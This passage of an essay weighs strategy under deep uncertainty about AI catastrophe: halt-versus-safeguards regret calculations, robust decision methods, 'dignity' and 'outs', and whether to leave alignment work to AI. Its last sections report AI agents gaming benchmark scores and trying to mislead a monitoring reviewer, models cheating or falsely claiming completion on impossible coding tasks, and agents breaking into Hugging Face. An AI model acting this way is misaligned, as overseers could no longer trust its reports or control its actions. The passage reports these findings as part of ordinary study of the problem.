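But she did have to choose the cases, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. It also depends on how much would be lost by halting.

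| Cases considered | Cost of a halt | Largest regret: continue | Safeguards | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 20%, 80% | 15 | 49 | 20 | 13.4 | Halt |
| 2%, 20% | 15 | 5 | 2.2 | 13.4 | Safeguards |
| 2%, 20%, 50% | 15 | 25 | 8 | 13.4 | Safeguards |
| 2%, 20%, 80% | 30 | 34 | 5 | 28.4 | Safeguards |

Without the 80% case, the halt goes from the best policy to the worst. If the lowest risk on the list is 2%, the halt wins only when the highest is above 63.5%. Irving's estimate of about 50% and Williams's of 70% both favour a halt when taken as exact figures. If each is instead the top of a range that starts at 2%, Irving's favours safeguards and Williams's still favours a halt. A modest rise in the cost of a halt, to more than 18.3 units, also makes safeguards win in the original three cases.

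Leaving out the 80% case is equivalent to giving it a probability of zero, but including it is also a judgement. Suppose a planner who wants to minimise her expected loss gives the 80% case some probability and divides the rest equally between 2% and 20%. She would prefer the halt to safeguards only if she gave the 80% case a probability of at least 28%. Someone who thinks 80% is barely possible may therefore reasonably reject the minimax answer.

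After this ranking, an analyst using Robust Decision Making would look at when each policy fails. If failure means a regret of more than 10 units, continuing fails when the baseline risk is above about 31%, safeguards fail above 55%, and the halt fails below about 6%. But if a halt would remove less than 62% of the risk, safeguards don't fail at any baseline risk.

This suggests a fourth policy of requiring safeguards now and preparing for a halt in case warning signs appear. Suppose the preparation costs 2 units on top of the safeguards, and halting later costs another 12. Because the halt starts late, the plan removes 70% of the risk instead of 80%. If the warning signs appear if and only if the baseline risk is 80%, the regrets are 4.2 units at a baseline risk of 2%, 2 units at 20%, and 10 units at 80%. The largest of these is lower than the largest regret for an immediate halt.

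But if the risk is 80% and no warning comes, the plan's regret is 22 units, which is worse than for safeguards alone. At 80% risk, a warning would have to come at least 72% of the time to keep the plan's expected regret to 13.4 units or less. The parties could still disagree about how likely a warning is, but that is a narrower question than p(doom), and they could at least say in advance which signs they would count as a warning.

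### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, tested robust methods on a problem with a possibly irreversible disaster. In their example, a town wants economic development, which will add pollution to its clear lake. The lake will suddenly turn cloudy, perhaps for good, if phosphorus rises above some level, and nobody knows exactly what that level is.

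ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, rebuilds the model. If X is the phosphorus level this year, next year's level is

0.2X + natural inflow + pollution

plus another 0.25 if X has reached the threshold, because the lake then starts recycling phosphorus. The natural inflow averages 0.1 a year. The town gains 1 unit of value for each unit of pollution it allows, but loses 10 units in every year that the lake is cloudy.

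Evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold of about 0.8, though anything from 0.3 to 0.9 is possible. If the town trusts this evidence completely, its best plan is to start with 0.31 units of pollution a year and increase the amount slowly. That works well if the threshold is 0.9, but if it is 0.3, the first year's pollution raises the phosphorus level from 0.125 to about 0.44, past the threshold. Even if the town then stopped polluting completely, recycling would keep the level there, so the lake would almost certainly stay cloudy.

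The exercise compares this plan, which trusts the town's evidence, with a much more cautious one that starts with almost no pollution. The cautious plan's regret is about 8 units if the threshold is 0.9, and the trusting plan's regret is about 293 units if it is 0.3. If those were the only two possibilities, the cautious plan would be better whenever the chance of the low threshold was above about 2.6%. But the town's evidence puts 0.3 more than three standard deviations from the average, so the trusting plan gives that possibility almost no weight. The figures are only illustrative, because the exercise doesn't fully reproduce the original results and its settings for the cautious plan were guessed from a graph.

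Lempert and Collins compared three definitions of a robust strategy with maximising expected utility and following the precautionary principle. Under the first definition, a robust strategy gives up some performance in the expected case to depend less on assumptions. Under the second, it gives acceptable results across a wide range of futures, and under the third, it keeps options open. Encouragingly, all three definitions led to similar strategies, at least in their lake example. They also concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough alternatives to choose from.

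The second condition is easy to overlook. A government that considers only carrying on or halting completely may have no robust policy to choose, however deep the uncertainty. In the three-policy example, nobody had listed the most robust policy at the start.

Later work on the same lake supports the warning about optimising. In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, the strategy that maximised expected utility performed far worse when researchers re-tested it under deep uncertainty. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) uses the lake to study disputes in which people disagree about what the problem is and how to solve it. AI policy has such disputes too, because people who mainly fear a rival country's AI will count different outcomes as failures than people who mainly fear an accident.

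The lake is an easier problem than AI in one important way, because in the model the town's measurements of the threshold become more accurate as the lake approaches it. A slow increase in pollution can therefore bring useful information in time. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether increasingly capable AI would give such warnings.

### Is robustness a good rule?

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether people should follow the rule behind much of this work, which they call robust satisficing. Under this rule, a planner chooses a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of cases, even if another policy does better in the most likely one. The rule is appealing because a policy that is best on one guess at the probabilities may be disastrous on another that fits the evidence equally well. Planners run that risk if they follow the philosopher John Broome's advice to make their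 best guess and maximise expected value.

Their main worry is that the rule relies on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. To say that a policy does well in "more" cases than another, a planner has to decide how much each case counts, and those weights look very much like probabilities. In the three-policy example, giving equal weight to 2%, 20% and 80% amounts to having a p(doom) of 34%. The rule then becomes an ordinary expected-loss calculation, which favours the halt.

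As a possible reply, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the evidence may be so poor that the right attitude is itself vague, and no single probability is correct. The weights then wouldn't be probabilities of anything being true. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this is, partly because advocates of Robust Decision Making often describe the true probabilities as unknown, which implies that they exist. The reply also doesn't help when the cases are possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

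They use an analogy with voting to argue that planners should look for policies that are good enough in many cases instead of policies that are the best in many cases. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined climate policy and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If somebody splits it into two versions with different subsidies, each gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%. Letting people vote for every option they find acceptable avoids this. The cases in a robustness analysis are like voters, and planners can split policies in the same way, such as by listing a one-year halt and a two-year halt separately.

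This argument counts against measuring success by regret, as Robust Decision Making usually does, because a policy's regret depends on which other policies are considered. Suppose we add a policy of accelerating AI, which brings 10 extra units of benefit but doubles the risk, capped at 100%. Its regret is 59 at the 80% estimate, but it does so well at the 2% estimate that the halt's largest regret rises from 13.4 to 21.4, while the largest regret for safeguards stays at 20. A planner who minimizes her largest regret would therefore switch from the halt to safeguards, even though she would never choose acceleration.

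Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard for what is acceptable, especially for global catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, the regret would be zero, but it would still be a catastrophe.

The planner still has to set a fixed standard, and the level she chooses changes which policy is acceptable in the most cases. If she accepts losses of up to 18 units, safeguards are acceptable in two of the three original cases and the other policies in only one. If she accepts losses of up to 35 units, the halt is acceptable in all three cases and the others in two. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that another voting method, with no standard of acceptability, might be better still. They also point out that nobody can yet show that Robust Decision Making leads to better long-run results, because those results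 are still in the future.

### Deciding what to compare

The philosopher Casey Helgeson thinks arguments about the right rule miss much of what these methods offer. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018), he points out that decision theory usually begins with a finished table of actions, possible states of the world and outcomes. Someone has to draw up that table first, and he suggests that doing so accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens.

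His example is a study of greater Boston's reservoirs. The researchers began by asking which combinations of rainfall and temperature would cause the existing system to fully meet demand less than 95% of the time, rather than by forecasting the region's climate in detail. This divided all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely a "too dry" climate was, which they could do more credibly than forecast every detail. Englander's procedure for p(doom) uses cut-offs for much the same reason.

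Under this simplification, a climate where supply meets demand 90% of the time and one where it does so 30% of the time both count as too dry, although the second is far worse. The dividing line also depends on which policy the researchers started with, which may give that policy too much prominence. They can reduce this problem by starting again from a different policy, but they may then have several pictures of the decision and no obvious way to choose among them.

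Harder problems need rougher simplifications. A study of water supply in southern California had 16 uncertain quantities and 24 possible strategies. A computer search summarized the leading strategy's failures in two scenarios that used only three of the quantities. The scenarios covered 75% of the failures, but the strategy succeeded in nearly 40% of the simulated futures they included. People could understand and discuss the result, but anyone who treated it as a precise account of when the strategy fails would often be wrong.

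Helgeson also discusses methods for improving the list of actions. In a plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, researchers began with a basic proposal to expand, then added protection against possible problems. Noise from a new runway was certain, so the plan included insulation or compensation from the start. The main airline might move to Paris, so the airport would attract other carriers as a hedge. If aircraft emissions rose by more than 10%, landing fees for the dirtiest planes would go up. AI companies' capability thresholds work rather like these conditional fees, and both are weaker if the people who set the trigger can move it later.

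A similar study of AI risk would need a model of how policies affect that risk. Engineers largely agree on how rain and heat change a reservoir's water supply, but AI researchers have no such agreement about how a treaty, a safety standard or a year's delay would change the chance of catastrophe. An analyst could build several rival models, including one where partial safeguards help and one where only a global halt does, and test each policy in all of them. If no policy did acceptably well in every model, the planner would still have to decide which model to believe.

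## Planning around an unlikely success

A planner who can't tell which model of AI risk is right may be tempted to believe the one in which her own plan works. The reasoning looks sensible enough:

1. If my plan can't work, humanity is lost anyway.
2. My effort therefore matters only in worlds where the plan works.
3. So I should act as if it will work.

The forum writer Raemon reports in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024) that Yudkowsky periodically complains about hearing this from people whose plans for AI rest on a doubtful assumption.

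The argument is partly right, because a planner may be able to do most of her good in the less likely world, as in the earlier example of a bleak world and a hopeful one. But that result came from multiplying what she could achieve in each world by how likely that world was, and someone who acts as if her plan will work skips this step. She also assumes that nobody else's plan can succeed, and therefore that her own can't do any damage if it fails.

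### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky answered the argument in his April 2022 "death with dignity" post. He thinks an unexpected piece of luck is much more likely to save humanity than a particular miracle chosen in advance. In the worlds he imagines where humanity survives, people kept working on the problem as it really was until something turned out to be easier than they had thought, and they had the resources and good sense to take advantage of it. A researcher who has spent years on a scheme that needs one specific stroke of luck may be badly placed to use a different one.

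He also doubts that people stop at one convenient assumption. Suppose a researcher assumes that AI progress will slow down, that the leading company will adopt her safety method, and that the method will still work on much more capable systems. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8%. She may remember making three modest gambles without noticing how unlikely they are to all succeed.

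Assumptions that tend to come true together are less of a problem. If each of the later two had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had come true, the chance of all of them coming true would be 7.2%. But the researcher has to estimate these chances, and Yudkowsky complains that people who reason this way usually don't keep track of how often they do it.

He also wants people to discount plans that look good on paper. He expects AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what their developers intend, to be like rocketry, where a basic mistake usually makes the rocket explode and hardly ever makes it fly better than planned. He would give a scheme that seemed certain to work, even to him, perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and he would give 0% to one that seemed 40% likely to work. Halving would turn 40% into 20%, not 0%, so he must think that a plan with visible weaknesses has many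 more hidden ones. This is plausible for a technology nobody has built before, but he offers no record of past plans to support the numbers. A literal 0% would also leave no way to rank the long shots that he thinks are all humanity has.

Finally, he thinks desperate schemes usually do harm. They take resources away from more realistic work, and the people who invent them tend to answer objections by saying that we're doomed otherwise.

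### Putting the probability back

Suppose one plan would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, but only if AI systems turn out to be easy to inspect. A second plan would raise it by 1 point either way. The table shows how much each plan would raise the chance overall.

| Chance of the hopeful world | Gain from the plan that needs it | Gain from the modest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 1 point |
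| 5% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2% | 0.4 points | 1 point |
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | 1 point |

The plan that needs the hopeful world is the better choice if that world has a 10% chance, even though the plan will probably achieve nothing. At 2% it is the worse choice. Someone who acts as if the hopeful world were certain compares 20 points with 1 in every row, so she would choose the same plan at 10%, at 2% or at one in a million. She is right to give more weight to worlds where she can change more, but she makes a mistake by ignoring how likely those worlds are.

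These figures hold only if the plan does no harm when it fails. Suppose the hopeful world has a 10% chance, and people in the other worlds have a 5% chance of survival, which the plan would cut to 3% by using up scarce researchers. The plan's overall gain then falls from 2 points to 0.2, and the modest plan is better. Anyone who assumes that humanity is lost anyway will overlook this harm, because they have already rounded the 5% down to zero.

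Yudkowsky wrote that if there were a good expected-value argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once. That limit is about right here. If the 20-point plan needs one assumption with a 20% chance, it gains 4 points in expectation and easily beats the modest plan. If it needs two, it gains 0.8 points and loses. But the limit depends on how much the plan would add if it worked. A plan that would add 50 points could rely on two such assumptions and still beat the modest plan, but not three.

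### Nine wrong predictions

Raemon has watched people make this mistake in an exercise based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn by experimenting, but in the exercise they have to write out a complete solution first, with a probability for each step. Raemon ran it separately with three junior alignment researchers. Each looked at a level, said it was basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, and then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they chose another assumption and gave it about 70% too. One eventually went down to 60%. All nine of their predictions were wrong.

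If the true chance of success had been 70% each time, and the attempts were independent, nine failures in a row would happen about one time in 50,000. Even at 28%, they would happen only about one time in twenty. Raemon's girlfriend got similar results from another group, some of whom said they were 90% sure.

A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One player solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given himself a suitably low probability of success. A third gave himself about a 50% chance on each of three attempts. He expected surprises but never foresaw what kind they would be, and he began to doubt whether long-term planning was possible.

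How a few people play a video game doesn't show how well alignment researchers plan their research, and Raemon points out that puzzles are more deliberately counterintuitive than real life. But the players had a better excuse than somebody planning for AI, because the game's designer had made sure that each level had a solution, and nobody has done that for the alignment problem. If a level looked impossible, the player must have been wrong about something, and the players' mistake was to assume that they had already identified what it was.

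### Dignity as a substitute goal

Yudkowsky still wanted people to work on long shots, but thought they would find it hard if survival was their only goal. He suggested aiming for "dignity" instead, which he measured in log odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, even if everyone dies.

One of his examples is research on reading an AI system's internal workings for signs that it plans to deceive people. In the least dignified world, nobody tries. It is slightly better if somebody tries but fails because the latest system uses a different format and there is no time to adapt. It is better still if researchers find a warning sign and tell the company's managers, who find reasonable-sounding reasons to go ahead. Humanity dies in all three cases, but the more people have done, the better placed they are if something else unexpectedly goes right.

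*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why a substitute goal might help. People who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing, even when they could improve the odds. They could try to change their psychology, which would be ideal but is very hard. They could persuade themselves that survival is likely, but one false belief leads to others. A researcher who has convinced herself that her safety method will work may also conclude that regulation is unnecessary. Or they could adopt a goal they can make progress towards. This affects their decisions less than a false belief would, because their picture of the world stays accurate.

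It can still lead to some bad decisions. For instance, the planner who averaged bits across a bleak world and a hopeful one picked the project that did less for survival.

People may also be poor judges of dignity. In a comment on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish's reply to Yudkowsky, one reader defended dignity as a more sensitive gauge than the chance of survival. Two plans may both seem to leave that chance at 0%, yet one may feel worth four units of dignity and the other three. The commenter accepted that the idea makes little sense if people can't detect such differences. They may not be able to, because people easily confuse what helps with what looks noble. Signing a brave open letter that everyone ignores may feel more dignified than improving a company's password policy, even if better passwords do more to stop someone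 stealing a dangerous model.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to dignity as a motive. He pictured his mother trapped in a vault, and argued that searching for dignified plans is different from searching for "plans which get my mother out of the damn vault". Ruby Bloom quotes this in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025) and replies that the two searches differ only for someone who is bad at making dignified plans. Bloom is right under Yudkowsky's definition, because a plan earns dignity only by making survival more likely. Turner's objection still applies to people who use the word in its ordinary sense.

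When Bloom's wife had cancer, he did many things so that, if she died, he wouldn't later think of something else he could have tried. She recovered. He isn't sure whether his motive was closer to Yudkowsky's or Turner's, or was something else.

### Playing to one's outs

Ladish agrees with Yudkowsky about trying to raise the log odds, but the phrase "dying with dignity" makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers the idea of an "out", which in the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is a draw that would still win a losing game. A player who is far behind should identify her outs and play as though one of them will come up, even if that is unlikely. For AI, an out is a development that would still allow humanity to survive.

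This is good advice in a card game. Justis Mills, a *Magic* player who reviewed Bloom's comparison, gave the example of a play that works only if a 10% event happens and then an independent 30% event does, which gives a 3% chance of winning. If careful play is certain to lose, only more slowly, the player should take the 3% chance.

She acts as if an unlikely card will come, much as the planner acts as if her plan will work. But she knows what is in her deck, so she can calculate the 3% chance and check that no other play would do better. Several of Ladish's readers replied that nobody has this knowledge about AI. One suggested that anyone who adopts the phrase should first imagine somebody repeatedly screaming at them that they will never know all their outs.

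The objection affects what the player should do. Suppose careful play would also win if her opponent made a mistake she hasn't foreseen. If the chance of such a mistake is more than 3%, she should play carefully, but she won't realise it because the mistake isn't on her list. For AI, the missing item might be a safety method that someone else is about to find. One commenter worried that people would adopt dangerous plans to gain time after unknowingly assuming that nobody on Earth had thought of anything better.

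Another reader expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes. One person might help a careful company go faster, believing the only hope is for it to build advanced AI first, while another might lobby for an international halt, believing that is the only hope. If each raises the chance of their own out by a percentage point and lowers the other's by the same amount, their efforts cancel out. This problem doesn't arise in a card game, where one player makes all the decisions.

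Ladish accepted that outs are very hard to find, but didn't think finding them was a different problem from increasing dignity. He said he didn't know of any outs. He was working on things that outs might require.

### What every successful plan needs

Ladish separates playing to your outs from wishful thinking in the same way. He tells people not to rely on "comfortable improbabilities", Yudkowsky's phrase for unlikely assumptions people adopt because they make a plan look workable. But he expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it is reasonable to work on one even if the others probably won't happen.

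Suppose humanity could survive in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance. If a researcher makes one of them 50% more likely, she raises the chance of survival by 0.5 percentage points. If she instead makes all five 50% more likely by improving something they all depend on, such as preventing the theft of dangerous models, she raises it by 2.5 points and doesn't have to guess which of the five will happen.

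Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, plans in a similar way in *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*. He looks for conditions that almost any good future with superintelligent AI would require. Superintelligence could make deception much easier, so people would need ways to verify what others were doing, which would depend on secure computers. It could also speed up an arms race, so countries would need to be able to deploy defences quickly. Drexler thinks a good future also requires a superintelligence that people can steer, and that having one would make these other conditions much easier to meet. Much of his plan therefore depends on steering, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to do.

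A condition can also seem necessary only because the planner hasn't thought of an alternative. Raemon's players believed the level was solvable only if each of their assumptions was true, and they were wrong every time. A planner can check by asking people with very different plans whether they need the condition too. If a campaigner for a halt and a company's safety team both want better security for AI models, the case for working on it is stronger than if only one of them does. The planner still has to ask how much she could improve security and who else is already trying to.

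### Whole plans and useful parts

Bloom suspects that talk of outs encourages people to look for the best complete strategy, from today's situation to survival, however unlikely it is to work. He thinks robust strategies of this kind are probably too hard to make, and that more plans should aim for something that would leave people better off, such as a decent understanding of how AI systems work internally, or at least a conversation with governments. He says he isn't confident about this.

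Raemon has more faith in people who have thought through everything that would have to go right for their research to pay off. When playing puzzle games, he often worked on whatever was easiest to change, then found it had nothing to do with the solution. In other games, he would gain 10 units of production, which felt like progress, then discover that he needed 100 to survive the next stage. Researchers in a field could make the same mistake if they collect useful results without asking how they fit together.

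A planner can take both warnings seriously by writing out a whole chain of events without relying on it. Suppose a researcher wants to build a tool that detects deception in AI systems. For a detection to lead to a general stop, somebody would have to tell the managers, the managers would have to stop, and their competitors would have to stop too or be too far behind to matter. If each step has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, a detection leads to a general stop less than 3% of the time. This suggests that an agreement between companies about how to respond to a detection might be worth more than a slightly better detector. The tool could still be worth building, because it might help in ways she hasn't foreseen.

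### Choice and morale

The question of whole plans and useful parts is about what to do, while much of the argument over dignity and outs is about how to stay motivated. Ladish says his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's. Two people who agree on the odds and on what each project would change should pick the same project, even if one talks about dignity and the other about outs.

The evidence on motivation is mostly personal. Ladish reports that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt a leading alignment researcher's motivation, but he doesn't know how common this is. He is very confident that the dignity framing is bad for him, and much less sure that his own phrase would suit most other people. Bloom finds that dignity basically works for him. He doubts that many people can stay motivated by a goal they think they will almost certainly miss. He suspects that those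 who seem to manage it are really trying to play their outs as well as possible, which he thinks is the same goal as dignity.

A phrase can also raise morale without improving choices. One of Ladish's readers said that "play to your outs" gave them "the illusion of having a strategy-and-life-philosophy" but didn't direct their attention anywhere useful. The reader worried that others liked it mainly because it was less depressing than Yudkowsky's version.

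*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* keeps expected value as the goal instead of substituting another. It argues, crediting the idea to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that even a small chance of saving humanity's whole future is worth as much in expectation as saving a planetary civilisation. Someone who becomes much more pessimistic should therefore let themselves feel upset, then go back to choosing whatever has the highest expected value. This separates the choice from the emotion, but it may not help someone who is struggling to get started. The size of the stakes also depends on the future being long and safe, which Thorstad disputes.

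How hard people work depends partly on morale and partly on choice. Yudkowsky says he fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, burned himself out to some degree, and now tries a little less hard. If he cared only about dignity, he would have had no reason to push himself harder at 50% than at 1%, because a bit of dignity counts the same at both. He evidently still works harder when his effort does more for survival itself. Bloom similarly advises people in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) to work more and play less when there is clear hope and a means of acting on it, and to give up less of their present lives when there isn't. He credits Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, with the idea of a trade between versions of yourself in different worlds, in which those who can achieve more would work harder so that the others can rest.

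Bloom describes his work as "creating space for miracles". He expects it probably won't help, but wants people to be able to take advantage of any luck that comes. He says doom hasn't changed what he values, and he refuses to comfort himself by pretending his plan will work. He has also noticed that certain doom can be easier to live with than a small chance of survival, because bad news then hurts less. Depression, too, makes people's predictions gloomier. He guesses that humanity has perhaps a 3% or 5% chance of survival, and finds it harder to keep that uncertainty in mind than to conclude that there is no hope.

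## Reasons for putting off planning, and what delay costs

Someone who has given up hope has no reason to plan. Other people who accept a high estimate still hope to help, but put off deciding how. Some are waiting for a better estimate of the risk, or for an accident serious enough to make governments act. Others expect more capable AI systems to work out the answer. Still others build up skills and savings for an opportunity they can't yet foresee. Each of these five kinds of delay, including giving up, is sometimes the right choice.

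### Waiting for a better estimate

The best reason to wait for a better estimate is that a policy with large downsides may turn out to be unnecessary. In the three-policy example, a planner who thinks the baseline risk is equally likely to be 2% or 80% expects to lose 23.2 units if she halts AI development now, but 16.5 if she can learn the true risk before choosing from the same policies.

But policies can get worse while she waits. If the knowledge and chips needed to build dangerous systems spread to more countries, for example, a halt will remove less of the risk. Let c be the share of the risk that a later halt would remove. If the risk turns out to be 2%, she carries on as before and loses 2 units. If it turns out to be 80%, she halts and loses 15 + 80(1 − c). The average of the two is

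expected loss from waiting = 48.5 − 40c

This is lower than 23.2 only if c is more than about 63%.

| Share of the risk that a later halt removes | Expected loss if she waits | Expected loss if she halts now |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| 70% | 20.5 | 23.2 |
| 60% | 24.5 | 23.2 |
| 55% or less | 26.5 | 23.2 |

The loss stops rising at 26.5 because she can use safeguards instead. If a later halt would cut the risk by only 50%, then at a baseline risk of 80% she would lose 55 units by halting and 51 by using safeguards.

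She can also use the break-even point to work out how long it is worth waiting. If a halt lost five percentage points of its effect every year, she would have a little over three years to find the answer, or less than two if it lost ten points a year.

All these figures assume that no catastrophe happens during the wait. If the true risk is 80%, and more than about 21 of those 80 percentage points fall during the wait, halting now is better even if a later halt would work just as well. The figures also assume that she learns the risk for certain. If her study gave the right answer only four times out of five, a later halt would have to remove at least 72% of the risk to make waiting worthwhile. Finally, the figures assume that late safeguards still cut the risk by 40%. If late safeguards cut it by only 20%, waiting for a halt that removes half the risk would lose 28.5 units instead of 26.5.

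### A halt that can be lifted

So far the planner has had to choose between halting permanently and learning more. If she can lift a halt, she may be able to halt now and still learn more. Suppose the halt has caused 3 of its 15 units of loss by the time she learns the true risk. If the risk is 2%, she lifts the halt and loses 5 units in all. If it is 80%, she keeps the halt and loses 31. Her expected loss is 18, compared with 23.2 for a permanent halt. Waiting without a halt beats this only if a later halt would still remove at least 76% of the risk, so halting first is better if waiting would make a later halt even a little less effective.

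Governments don't always lift restrictions once the reason for them is gone. But even if there were a 50% chance that an unnecessary halt stayed in place, her expected loss would be 20.6, still lower than 23.2.

The more serious doubt is whether the planner could learn the risk during a halt. Researchers could keep testing existing models. They could also work on security, as OpenAI did during its partial pause in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that most of the training compute still going to its Astra models between 20 July and 6 August was for testing safety and security improvements. But if researchers can only find out how a much more capable system behaves by building one, a halt would also stop the planner from learning whether she could safely lift it.

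### Waiting for a warning

People who wait for a warning event doubt that any estimate will persuade governments to act. They think a frightening accident might, and they see little point in designing policies that nobody would adopt before then.

Suppose a warning comes only if the baseline risk is 80%, and it comes early enough for a halt to be fully effective. A planner who carries on as before until she sees a warning does better than one who halts now only if real danger would produce a warning at least 73% of the time. She can improve on this by treating the absence of a warning as only weak evidence of safety, and requiring safeguards if none has come by a certain date. Waiting is then better than halting now as long as real danger would produce a warning at least 44% of the time.

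But she has to decide in advance on that date, what counts as a warning, and what she will ask governments to do in response. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, anyone waiting for a warning had to judge whether this counted. A person with no plan could easily decide that it wasn't serious enough and wait for the next one.

### Which work should come early

How much is lost by delaying also depends on the kind of work. Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that specialised research on a distant danger is usually worth more if done later, because we are "nearsighted" about the future. Somebody might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then discover that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done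 in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

He thought other work was worth more if it came early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. People who train early in their careers have longer to use their skills. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of other people's work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Money and political influence are also worth acquiring early because people can use them on whatever turns out to matter.

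Some research has to start early because each stage depends on the one before. Ord was least certain about this reason, since the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. He also made exceptions for early specialised research that shows whether a risk is credible, attracts academics to the field, or helps with fundraising.

Working out a strategy is mostly what Ord calls course setting, which he wanted people to do early. His argument therefore supports postponing some of the work in a plan, but not the planning itself.

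Ord based his timetable on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading researchers. He recommended more course setting, training and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that. That decade is now over, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If dangerous AI could follow soon afterwards, it is already time for specialised work, and investments that take twenty or thirty years to double will not help. If dangerous AI is more likely to arrive around 2050, much of Ord's original advice still holds.

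In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for this uncertainty instead of waiting for it to go away. He thinks the uncertainty matters even more for how a community divides its work than for one person's choices. For example, some people could do research that is useful only if transformative AI arrives soon, while others train or recruit in case it arrives later.

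### Leaving the work to AI

The best reason for leaving the problem to AI is that future AI systems could be much better and cheaper researchers than today's humans, and there is now some evidence for this. If they are, a year of human work now might be worth less than an afternoon of machine work in 2028.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave a team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults in AI models to fix, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and got a score on several benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never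 seen.

Chen and Wen's team also asked 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the humans received $150.

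The comparison is biased in favour of the machines, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Researchers at the leading AI companies might also have had better ideas.

One result seems directly relevant to strategy. The team ran the automated researchers 30 times with a human idea as a starting point and 30 times without one, and the human ideas made no difference. But people had already chosen the fault, the benchmarks and the rules for all 60 runs. Those choices mattered, because when the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI systems search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

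Strategy has no such benchmark, because nobody can try 150 treaties to see which one prevents a catastrophe, as an agent can try 150 training methods in two days. Cheating would also be harder to catch. The team's monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about what its method did. The monitor could compare each agent's actions with written rules, while a government checking an AI system's plan for bias would have much less to compare it with.

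*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that research delegated to AI systems could be badly misleading even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. The risk arises in tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgement is reliably flawed. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. One example in the paper is steering a body of research, which requires judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

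Combining evidence can also go wrong. Suppose ten AI-written papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones, because copies of one model share the same training.

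They also cite figures from the companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Coding is very different from policy, but the results are a bad sign for anyone who hopes AI will find a safe plan, because there may be no such plan and an AI might claim to have found one anyway.

OpenAI expects automated researchers to help with alignment, and said in September 2026 that it already had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction. But according to its own data, it has delegated little strategy to AI. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its research agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful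 tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. OpenAI says it can't assume that work on alignment and safety will keep pace with AI's capabilities.

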